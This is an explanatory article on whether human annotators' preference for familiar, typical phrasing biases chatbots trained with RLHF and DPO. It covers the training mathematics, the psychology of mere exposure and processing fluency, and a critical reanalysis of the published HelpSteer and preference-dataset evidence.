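# How annotators' preference for familiar phrasing can bias chatbots trained on human preferences

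## How do people's choices between answers train a chatbot?

Companies that build chatbots train them on people's choices between candidate answers. An annotator, a person paid to compare or rate answers, reads two or more replies to the same prompt and marks the one they prefer. Training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model toward the kind of reply annotators like, so it also reproduces their biases. Researchers suspect that one of these biases is a preference for familiar phrasing. Annotators may choose between two equally good answers by picking the one with more familiar wording, without noticing that the wording decided it. Training could then amplify a slight preference until the chatbot phrases nearly everything the same way.

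Suppose the prompt asks for a joke about coffee. One answer is "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" The other is "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself." Both jokes come from an illustration in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presented the best-known version of the familiar-phrasing explanation. There is no record of an annotator choosing between them, but suppose that they are equally good, that the first follows a familiar question-and-pun pattern while the second is fresher, and that an annotator hesitates for a moment and clicks on the first.

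### Before the click

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model makes a poor assistant. If asked for a joke about coffee, it may write three more requests, because its training text includes lists of requests.

To turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage doesn't use comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the fullest public account of the whole process. It describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT. InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by OpenAI's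 contractors.

The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to one prompt, and annotators compare them. A preference pair is two answers with a label marking the one the annotator preferred. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having annotators rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

The ranking screen encouraged annotators to mark a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, and the researchers dropped the ties before training. If the annotator had marked the coffee jokes as a tie, the comparison would have had no effect on training. The close calls that do affect training are those in which the annotator still preferred one answer, and familiar wording is one possible reason for that preference.

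### Who clicks, and on what instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often candidates ranked answers the same way the researchers did. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). The labelers surveyed two years earlier for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), another OpenAI project, were more likely to be White and American. The pool of labelers can therefore change considerably from one project to the next, even within a company.

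The InstructGPT annotators judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues printed the instructions from their final evaluations, which include clear language and not rambling as examples of helpfulness. None of the printed examples of helpfulness mentions originality. In borderline cases, annotators were told to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. In a separate test for toxic language, which measured the finished models and did not train them, annotators gave high "continuity" marks to text that would not surprise them if they saw it online.

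Even with shared instructions, the training annotators agreed only 72.6% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many such judgements do not report a settled preference, because people often construct one on the spot from cues in the situation. Their data concern ratings of harm, so they do not show that wording is such a cue, but it seems that it could be when annotators choose between two equally good jokes.

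Developers differ in how much they leave to annotators' judgment. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit in 2022, and did not filter workers for agreement. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all.

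Outsiders know little about current commercial practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average was about 41 out of 100. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies tend to do poorly on data acquisition, the group of questions that includes what instructions data workers receive. Academic papers leave gaps too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology research and found that the papers reported annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of them and released the guidelines for 34.1%. The missing proficiency figures make a bias toward familiar phrasing harder to study, since what counts as familiar depends on what a person has read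 and in which language.

### From a click to a score

Annotators cannot read everything a chatbot might write, so developers train a stand-in for them. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its score, and training sets the scores so that they predict which answer people would choose. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

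Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the difference.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 60 of 100 annotators click on the police-report joke, the best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4. The label on a preference pair doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing. An annotator who found the joke funnier supplies the same training signal as one who found it easier to take in, and the reward model will score similar jokes higher in either case.

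### From scores to a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself, this process would drift toward whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the chatbot for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The aim is the highest expected reward, minus β times the divergence from the reference model:

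maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y an answer, π the chatbot in training and π_ref the reference model. E is the average over prompts and the chatbot's answers to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same answers, so it grows as the chatbot favours answers that the reference model would seldom give. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference and set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014 points of reward. Their main models were also trained with an extra term that kept up the prediction of ordinary text. The balance between reward and penalty determines how far a small, steady difference in reward can move the chatbot.

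After this training, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. Any account of how annotators' taste affects a chatbot has to weigh the harm against this large gain.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter process because, as Coyne explains, it leaves out the reward model and reinforcement learning. It tunes the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, again with the reference model as the baseline. Dropping the reward model doesn't clean the data, so the click on the police-report joke still enters training.

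### Measuring how expected a phrase is

To study the lean toward familiar phrasing, researchers need a number for how expected a piece of text is. The usual choice is its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the text. The model works token by token, each time taking the earlier words into account. With invented probabilities, the end of the first joke might come out like this:

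| Token | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| it | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| got | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| mugged | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| ! | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| Sum | | −5.12 |
| Average per token | | −1.28 |

Numbers closer to zero mean more expected text. The sum and the average can move in opposite directions. Without the exclamation mark, the sum would be −4.61 and the average −1.54, so adding that easily predicted token makes the whole phrase less probable but raises the average. Longer answers tend to have lower sums because each token adds another negative number, so a study has to state which measure it uses. For "took a gap year", invented probabilities of 0.02, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.9 give a sum of −9.54 and an average of −2.38, making it the less expected phrase on either measure.

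### Familiar to a person, typical to a model

Familiar wording is wording the annotator has met often. Typical wording is wording to which a base model gives high probability, so its log-likelihood depends on the model and the text rather than on the reader. Typicality can still stand in for familiarity because a base model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and many people have read the phrases that are common there.

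Typical wording is not always familiar to the annotator, and familiar wording is not always typical. "Gap year" is an everyday expression for a British school-leaver and may be opaque to an equally capable annotator who learned English in Dhaka, but a given base model assigns it the same probability whoever is reading. Someone who reads chatbot answers all day may also grow used to phrases that were rare in the base model's training text. Typicality also varies with the model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) defines it as predictability under a particular "reader model", and another reader model could rank the same phrases differently. Most studies measure typical wording, and hardly anyone has recorded what individual annotators have read, so the results apply to familiar wording only to the extent that typicality matches what annotators find familiar.

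### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues use the name typicality bias for the tendency to prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. They write the reward that people's choices imply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well the answer does its job, log π_ref(y | x) is its log-likelihood under a base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The last term is noise; as written it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to one prompt are compared. If α is zero, typicality makes no difference to the choice. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers wins more than half the time. Suppose the coffee jokes differed in average log-likelihood by as much as the two phrases above, 1.10 per token. An α of about 0.36 would then produce the score difference of 0.4, and with it the 60% of clicks. The formula itself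 uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, a sum, whereas the test on human ratings in which Zhang and colleagues report a positive α uses the per-token average, and a value of α means nothing until one knows which.

Improbable text is often improbable because something is wrong with it, and an annotator who marks down a garbled sentence shows no bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reviews earlier findings that support this. Making a model's word choices more random adds incoherence more reliably than novelty, and quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. The definition accounts for this by holding true quality, r_true, fixed, but that is hard to do with real answers.

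Typicality bias also differs from three better-known biases in preference data. A preference for length favours the longer answer, which can look more helpful (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), however common or odd its phrasing. A preference for formatting favours headings, bullet points and bold type, which can change while every sentence stays the same. A preference for flattery, or sycophancy, favours answers that agree with the user or praise them. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government project that collects people's votes between chatbots, lists sycophancy separately from answer style. The two coffee jokes differ in length by at most one word, have no formatting and flatter nobody, so none of these three preferences would explain a steady majority for the police-report joke.

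## Why might readers prefer familiar wording without noticing?

Zhang and colleagues draw on four ideas from psychology to explain typicality bias. People tend to like things they have encountered often (mere exposure) and to think better of things that are easy to process (processing fluency). They also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and they may accept information that fits their expectations less critically (schema congruity). Zhang and colleagues cite this research as a reason to expect the bias, then look for it in people's ratings. They don't test which of the four, if any, influences annotators' choices.

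The original experiments differ a good deal from annotation. Many showed people nonsense words, simple shapes or faces, often for only a second or two, and asked how much they liked them. An annotator compares two meaningful answers, can reread them, and has instructions about what counts as good. So each idea needs at least one further assumption to explain why an annotator would choose the police-report joke.

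### Liking what has become familiar

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, had 72 people learn to pronounce twelve invented words that he said were Turkish. Each person saw some words more than others, from two words shown 25 times to two never shown. Zajonc varied which words each person saw most often, so that a pleasant-sounding word could not skew the result. He then told people that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each one meant something good or bad. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. The same was true for all but one of a set of Chinese-like characters that people had only looked at.

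Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of two decades of later research found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. If ratings of often-seen and unfamiliar items follow bell curves of equal width, then with a correlation of that size, the often-seen item would get the higher rating in about 65% of random pairings.

Annotators can't be expected to show the same lean, because they already know most of the phrases they read. Zajonc discusses an experiment by Amster and Glasman in which extra exposures to ordinary English words made no difference. He argues that this is because liking grows with the logarithm of exposure. Going from one encounter to ten then has as much effect as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so ten more encounters with a word someone has already seen a thousand times add almost nothing. If mere exposure affects annotators, it must work through large differences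 in exposure built up over years of reading. The bias term in Zhang and colleagues' formula also rises with a logarithm, but of a model's probability rather than of one person's encounters.

Some older studies compared words that people meet at very different rates. Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 126 of the pairs, most students chose the word that was more common in print. But people may write "success" more often than "failure" because they already prefer success. Common words may also be easier to say, so in 1960 Frincke and Johnson used pairs of words that sound alike and asked which was more pleasant. People picked the more common word in 1,836 of 3,132 choices, or 59%. The words still differed in meaning, so people may sometimes have chosen the more common word because it named something nicer.

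An annotator who has heard question-and-pun jokes since childhood might feel a faint liking for the police-report joke that they don't feel for the cold-brew joke, and naturally rely on that liking when asked which joke is better. An experiment that Becknell, Wilson and Baird published in 1963 set up a similar choice. They showed women slides of nonsense syllables, some more often than others, and then let them choose between boxes of nylon stockings that carried the syllables as brand names. The women tended to choose the syllable they had seen more often. Shoppers choosing between unknown brands have little else to judge by. The same is true of an annotator comparing two equally good jokes, but not of one who can see that an answer is wrong.

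An annotator could prefer a question-and-pun joke because its pattern is familiar, even if the joke itself is new to them. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) showed people strings of letters that followed hidden rules, and people then liked new strings that followed the rules more than new strings that broke them. This kind of preference may be fragile, though. In later experiments by Newell and Bright, it appeared only when people saw the test strings under the same conditions as the strings they had learned from, and an annotation screen may have little in common with the places where people usually hear jokes.

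### Mistaking ease for quality

Repetition makes things easier to take in, and psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, argue that this ease itself makes people like things more. If they are right, anything else that makes an object easier to process should also make people like it more, even the first time they see it.

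One experiment used slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects. Just before each picture, a faint outline appeared too briefly to be noticed. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In another experiment, Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded the activity of people's facial muscles. Easily processed pictures produced more activity in the muscle used to smile, and did so within three seconds, before people rated them. Easy processing therefore seems to be mildly pleasant in itself.

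Winkielman and Fazendeiro then tested whether people rely on that pleasant feeling when judging what they like. They played background music and told some participants that it might affect how they felt about the pictures. Those participants stopped preferring the easier pictures, apparently because they attributed their feelings to the music. Participants who were told instead that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the easier pictures.

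Schwarz (2018) argues that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to where those feelings come from. If so, familiar wording could sway annotators without their noticing. An annotator who reads "Why did the coffee" knows at once what sort of sentence is coming, so reading it is easy and slightly pleasant. Nothing on the screen warns the annotator that the wording caused this feeling, so the annotator takes it as a sign that the joke is good.

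The InstructGPT instructions counted clear language as part of helpfulness, so mistaking familiar wording for clarity would be hard to catch. Under those instructions, an answer deserves credit for being easy to read if it explains the matter well, but an annotator may feel the same ease when its phrases are merely familiar.

Fluency doesn't always have this effect. Reber and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that ease produces a noticeable feeling mainly when it is unexpected. For example, you feel a jolt of familiarity when you see your dentist at an airport, but not at the surgery. If so, an answer made entirely of stock phrases might gain little, since the reader soon expects it to be easy. Reber and Schwarz also found that people preferred circles that stood out sharply from their background only when they saw them briefly, and that the preference was gone at ten seconds. Annotators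 usually look at an answer for longer than that, but the comparison is loose because a circle is fully visible after a moment, while a text has to be read phrase by phrase.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, report that fluency effects depend on whether the source of the ease matches what people are judging. Ease that comes from phrasing may therefore influence a choice between jokes more than a choice between two solutions to an equation, or the other way round, and experiments with pictures can't settle which.

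### Truth, frequency and expectation

Annotators often judge whether answers are true as well as whether they are pleasant to read. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated statements that were repeated each time as increasingly likely to be true. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) list it among the effects of ease of processing, along with a 1999 finding by Reber and Schwarz that statements seem truer in colours that are easy to read.

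An annotator may have to compare two explanations of why bread rises without knowing which is right. If one uses phrases the annotator has often seen in recipes, it may feel like something they already knew. However, the illusory truth experiments repeated whole statements, so the students had already seen the claims as well as the wording. The colour experiment is closer because it made a claim easier to read without repeating it, but it changed the print rather than the phrasing. Neither kind of experiment shows that a new claim seems truer in familiar words than in unfamiliar ones.

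The availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973, is harder to connect to annotation. People think that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K are easier to recall. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) treat this as another effect of fluency, in which people mistake ease of recall for frequency. But annotators rarely have to judge frequency. Availability would affect their choice only if they thought the police-report joke was more normal because similar jokes come to mind, and then thought it was better because it was more normal.

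A schema is a person's stored expectation of how something usually goes. For jokes in English, it might include a question, a pause and a pun. Zhang and colleagues take schema congruity theory to predict that people accept information less critically when it fits a schema. If so, the annotator would recognise the police-report joke as a joke straight away and not stop to ask how good it was, but would look more closely at the cold-brew joke and perhaps judge it more harshly.

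One of the papers that Zhang and colleagues cite for this theory gives reason to doubt that prediction. In three experiments with new products, published in 1989, Meyers-Levy and Tybout found that people rated products that differed moderately from what they expected of the category above those that fitted perfectly or hardly fitted at all. Working out a small mismatch seems to be satisfying. If people judge jokes the way they judge products, they could well prefer the cold-brew joke, and schema congruity would count against a general preference for typical text.

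### From faster reading to liking

Few of these experiments involved phrases, so it isn't obvious that familiar phrases are easier to process. Arnon and Snider tested this in 2010 by asking people to decide as quickly as possible whether four-word phrases were possible in English. People responded faster to phrases that are common as a whole, such as "don't have to worry", than to less common ones, such as "don't have to wait", even though the researchers had matched the phrases for the frequency of their parts. The effect held across the whole range of frequencies, so it isn't limited to fixed idioms.

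Arnon and Snider found that people process common phrases faster, which supports the first step from familiar wording to a biased choice. They didn't ask anyone which phrases they liked, though. Experiments with invented words give some support for the second step, from speed to liking. Reber and colleagues cite experiments by Whittlesea and Shimizu in which people found nonwords such as "hension" both familiar and pleasant, presumably because the nonwords were easier to read than people expected.

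*Liking words as a function of the experienced frequency of their occurrence* (Sluckin, Colman and Hargreaves, 1980) tested real words ranging from very unfamiliar to very familiar, and found that liking rose with familiarity but fell again for the most familiar words. If annotators follow this pattern, they would prefer a fairly familiar phrase to an obscure one, and might also prefer it to a cliché.

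### When familiarity stops pleasing

*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found the same pattern for repetition, with liking typically rising with exposure and then falling. How soon it falls seems to depend partly on whether people notice the repetition. In an experiment by Van den Bergh and Vrana, liking rose over the first nine exposures. By 27 exposures, it had risen further if the repetition was inconspicuous but fallen if it was obvious.

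Attention also matters, at least in music. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner found that people who heard music in the background preferred the pieces they had heard more often. With repetition, people who listened closely liked the most realistic pieces more at first and then less. Montoya and colleagues found no such downturn for sounds in general, so the musical result may not be typical. Still, annotation is more like close listening than background listening, and someone who reads dozens of chatbot answers a day may grow tired of a stock opening that a new annotator finds pleasant.

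Even when people aren't tired of a phrase, they may enjoy a small change to it more than the original. Giora, Fein and colleagues (2004) ran six experiments on this idea, which they call optimal innovation, in *Weapons of Mass Distraction*. The title is an example, because readers take in the new phrase while recalling "weapons of mass destruction". People rated this sort of twist as more pleasing than wording that was either more or less familiar. The cold-brew joke fits the description fairly well, since it applies a stock remark about school-leavers to coffee. An annotator who doesn't know the phrase "gap year" would miss the twist, so even a taste for novelty depends on what the reader already knows.

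Annotators might also notice that an answer is a cliché and mark it down for that. According to Reber and colleagues, people disregard ease of processing as evidence once they attribute it to something irrelevant, such as repetition. Bornstein's meta-analysis fits this view, since it found much larger exposure effects for things people had perceived without awareness than for things they had consciously seen (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992, *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*). But Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, did not find the effect in three experiments on things that people could not recognise. Annotators consciously read every word but may not notice how the wording influences their choice, which is a different kind of unawareness from failing to see a picture that flashes past.

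The mere exposure effect doesn't always replicate under ordinary conditions. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which younger and older adults looked at 24 faces, some of them repeatedly. A few minutes later, they saw those faces again with 24 new ones and rated how much they thought they would like each person. Although the researchers followed procedures from earlier, successful experiments, they found substantial evidence that repetition had no overall effect on liking.

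The fluency explanation also has gaps. The six experiments in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* found that repeated letters, nonwords and images gained more liking when people also rehearsed them mentally, which the usual fluency account doesn't explain. Annotators, though, have little reason to rehearse the phrases they read. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, cite research in which people like designs with features that are hard to process. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) conclude that people usually think better of things that are easy to process but can also think better of difficult ones, for example when they believe difficulty is a sign of value. An annotator who associates dense prose with expertise might choose the harder to read of two medical answers.

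### Whole texts and expert readers

Experiments with whole texts come closer to what annotators do. In a 2024 study, Porter and Machery mixed poems by well-known English-language poets with poems that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in their styles. In one experiment, 696 people with no special expertise rated poems on 14 qualities, and they rated the AI poems more favourably on qualities including rhythm and beauty. Readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by AI, so a fondness for AI doesn't explain the preference. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts find the AI poems easier to understand and mistake the complexity of the human poems for incoherence.

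If ease of reading affects judgements of quality, we would expect this result. The study resembled annotation in that ordinary readers judged complete, meaningful texts that they could take in whole. But they rated poems on scales instead of choosing between two answers to the same request. The study also didn't isolate familiar wording, so the AI poems may have scored higher because their subjects were plainer or their rhymes more regular. ChatGPT had already been trained on human preferences, so readers may have liked its poems partly because annotators had earlier rewarded the same qualities, whatever those were.

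Expert readers might judge differently. Reber and colleagues review studies in which people without art training preferred simple, symmetrical designs, while people with training preferred complex, asymmetrical ones. In music, novices preferred typical chord progressions and experts didn't. Reber and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may find complex work easier to process because they have seen or heard so much of it. In that case they follow the same feeling of ease as everyone else, and poets hired as annotators would still prefer familiar wording, though different wording would be familiar to them. Alternatively, experts may set that feeling aside and judge by ideas and norms of good taste. Poets might then mark down a smooth but conventional poem even though they enjoyed reading it.

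Having to write a reason for each choice may make annotators less swayed by ease of reading, but it may also lead them to choose answers that people enjoy less. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, people who had to explain why they liked a poster before choosing one enjoyed their choice less at home than people who chose on instinct.

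## Do preference datasets show that raters favour typical text?

In the preference data researchers have tested, annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability. The tendency is modest, and nobody has yet shown that the wording causes it, because probable answers may also be better. Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias by comparing answers that annotators had rated equally correct. A second test covered more datasets but did not control for quality.

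### The HelpSteer test

HelpSteer is an NVIDIA dataset of chatbot answers with human ratings. Annotators rated each answer on several qualities, including correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues used the correctness rating to measure how well an answer does its job (r_true in their formula) and the helpfulness rating as the reward that people's judgements imply. They then paired answers to the same prompt and counted the one with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner, rather than having annotators choose between the two.

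If annotators cared only about correctness, then typicality shouldn't help to predict the winner among equally correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings and calculated the average log-likelihood per token of each answer under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the results:

P(A rated more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)))

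Here ℓ is an answer's average log-likelihood per token. The correctness terms cancel because they are equal. The best-fitting α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. The 95% intervals are therefore roughly 0.43 to 0.71 and 0.51 to 0.79. Chance is very unlikely to explain estimates this far from zero.

Matching on correctness discards about three quarters of the pairs, so Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

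| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Rise in win probability, −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 matched | 0.57 | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 matched | 0.65 | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283 adjusted | 0.46 | 1.80 | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283 adjusted | 0.49 | 1.83 | 29 points |

### How strong is the lean?

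An α of 0.57 means that an answer's log-odds of winning rise by 0.57 when its average log-likelihood is one unit higher than its rival's. One unit is a large gap, since it makes each token about 2.7 times as probable on average. Few of the matched pairs differ by that much, so the table also uses standard deviations, which measure how widely the differences between answers spread. The reported figures imply that one standard deviation is about 0.6 units in the matched pairs.

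Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Two equally typical answers each have odds of 1, or a 50% chance of winning. With an odds ratio of 1.42, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival has odds of 1.42, or a 59% chance of winning, about 9 points more than in an even match. The 17 to 19 points in the table cover two standard deviations, from an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival, which wins about 41% of the time, to an answer one standard deviation more typical, which wins about 59%.

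Most pairs differ by less than that. If the differences follow a bell curve, the more typical answer wins about 57% of matched pairs overall. In a blog post, Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that annotators "consistently prefer" familiar text to equally valid alternatives, which is true only on average. A news article, The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, reported that raters "almost always" picked the answers that base models ranked as most likely, but odds of 1.42 are far too low to support that.

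For the coffee jokes, the invented probabilities for "it got mugged!" and "took a gap year" differed by 1.10 units per token. With an α between 0.57 and 0.65, raters would prefer the more typical phrase 65% to 67% of the time. But a gap of 1.10 is nearly two standard deviations, so only a small share of the matched HelpSteer pairs would show a preference that strong.

The adjusted fit has a smaller α but a larger odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe its effects as similar but slightly smaller, which is true of α. The odds ratio also depends on how much the answers differ in typicality, and one standard deviation in the full set works out at about 1.3 units, twice as much as in the matched pairs. This larger spread outweighs the slightly smaller effect of each unit.

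These values of α also apply only to the per-token average. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a difference of 0.1 in the average is a difference of 10 in the sum. An α of 0.57 on the average would therefore be 0.0057 on the sum.

### Four more datasets

Most preference datasets don't rate correctness separately, so for these Zhang and colleagues used a simpler count. They drew 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and recorded how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one. If preference and likelihood were unrelated, this would happen 50% of the time. They repeated the count with five base models, all smaller than the two in the HelpSteer regression.

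| Base model | TL;DR (people) | HelpSteer-v2 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Skywork (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.4% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 60.8% | 59.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 56.2% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.3% | 58.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.4% | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.6% |

The column headings show who labelled each dataset. All twenty figures are above 50%. Zhang and colleagues write that the rates exceed chance by 4 to 12 points, but their chart shows two smaller gaps, both on TL;DR, of 2.4 points for Gemma-3-4B and 1.6 points for Qwen3-4B. A sample of 2,500 pairs has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the Qwen figure is consistent with no preference for typical text.

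TL;DR contains human comparisons of summaries from the OpenAI summarisation project mentioned earlier. It is one of only two datasets here labelled entirely by people, and it shows the weakest effect, averaging 54% across the five models. The other, HelpSteer-v2, averages 59%, but it is NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer, so those two are hardly independent. The clearest evidence about human raters therefore comes from two related datasets, and the effect in TL;DR is much weaker.

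UltraFeedback isn't direct evidence about human raters because GPT-4 supplied its labels, although Zhang and colleagues count it as evidence about "human annotators". Its average is also 59%. A childhood of hearing question-and-pun jokes can't explain GPT-4's choices, and neither can any pleasure that people take in easy reading. GPT-4 may have picked up people's taste in training, or it may have rated better answers higher when those answers also happened to be more probable. If the second explanation accounts for GPT-4's choices, it could also account for people's.

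Zhang and colleagues also note that larger base models show higher rates. This is broadly true within a model family. Llama-3.1-70B has higher rates than Llama-3.1-8B on all four datasets, and Gemma-3-27B's rates match or exceed Gemma-3-4B's. But Qwen3-4B, one of the two smallest models, has the highest rates on HelpSteer-v2 and Skywork. Even a consistent trend would be hard to interpret. A larger model may be better at estimating how common a phrase is, but it is also more accurate on facts and better at following arguments, so its probabilities may also track quality more closely.

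The description of this test doesn't state whether "likelihood" means the per-token average or the sum, which would favour short answers.

In the October 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues present these percentages as a measure of how much annotators favour typical text. In a version submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, they presented the same percentages as the rate at which base models agree with annotators, and concluded that base models already lean toward what people prefer before any preference training. The percentages are compatible with both interpretations, since they show only that preference and probability tend to go together.

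### Perhaps typical text is simply better

Annotators could produce a positive α without favouring typical text. Improbable text is often faulty, and they may mark it down for its faults. They may also prefer relevant answers, and because a base model's probabilities depend on the prompt, an answer that addresses the question will usually be more probable than one that strays from it.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in helpfulness. For example, two explanations of why bread rises may contain the same facts, but one may present them in a baffling order. An annotator could fairly rate both equally correct and the clearer one more helpful. The regression relies on pairs like this because it predicts which answer received the higher helpfulness rating, and pairs that tied on both ratings give it no information. In every pair it learns from, annotators saw some difference besides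 correctness. Typicality bias may explain the higher rating, but so may differences in clarity, relevance, tone or level of detail.

Correctness ratings are also coarse, so two answers with the same rating may still differ in how correct they are. If the more correct one is usually more probable, the regression will attribute some of the effect of correctness to typicality.

The standard deviations above give some reason to take this seriously. They imply that answers with different correctness ratings differ much more in likelihood than answers with equal ratings do. That doesn't show whether higher-rated or lower-rated answers tend to be more probable, since a broken answer may be improbable because it is garbled or very probable because it repeats itself. But it suggests that likelihood and quality are related in HelpSteer, and matching on a single rating is unlikely to separate them completely.

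The problem is worse for the coffee jokes. An explanation of yeast can be more or less correct, but two jokes might both get full marks for being about coffee even though one is much funnier. Typicality bias matters most to the theory in creative writing, where many answers are equally acceptable, but matching answers on correctness controls least for quality there. Zhang and colleagues don't report α separately for creative and factual prompts.

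Zhang and colleagues' main reply is that typicality predicts helpfulness even after they account for correctness. This answers the simplest objection, that raters prefer probable answers because they contain fewer mistakes, except where the ratings are too coarse to capture differences in correctness. It doesn't rule out that raters prefer these answers because they are clearer or more relevant. Zhang and colleagues can also point out that two base models from different developers gave similar results, so α isn't specific to one model. But both models learned from huge collections of human writing, so if clear writing is more predictable, it should be more predictable to both.

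I think the bias explanation depends on why raters lean toward typical answers, even though a reward model trained on these ratings will learn to score such answers higher in any case. If typical answers win only because they are clearer, then two equally clear jokes should get equal scores, and training should not push the chatbot toward the police-report joke. In that case, developers who tried to remove the lean would also be teaching the chatbot to write less clearly.

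However, unmeasured quality can make a real bias look smaller as well as create the appearance of one. Helpful answers often contain exact figures, proper names and technical terms, which are hard to predict. If annotators reward these details, α falls, and the true preference for typical wording could be stronger than 0.57. We can't tell from the HelpSteer result which effect is larger.

### Length, openings and odd sentences

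Length could also produce a positive α. The first words of a text are harder to predict than later ones because little text comes before them. A long answer averages its opening with more of the easier words, so it tends to look more typical. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* gives an extreme example from a study of very short stories. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 units of unpredictability per token when the researchers left out the writing prompt. They then put the prompt in front of every story, which removes much of this problem.

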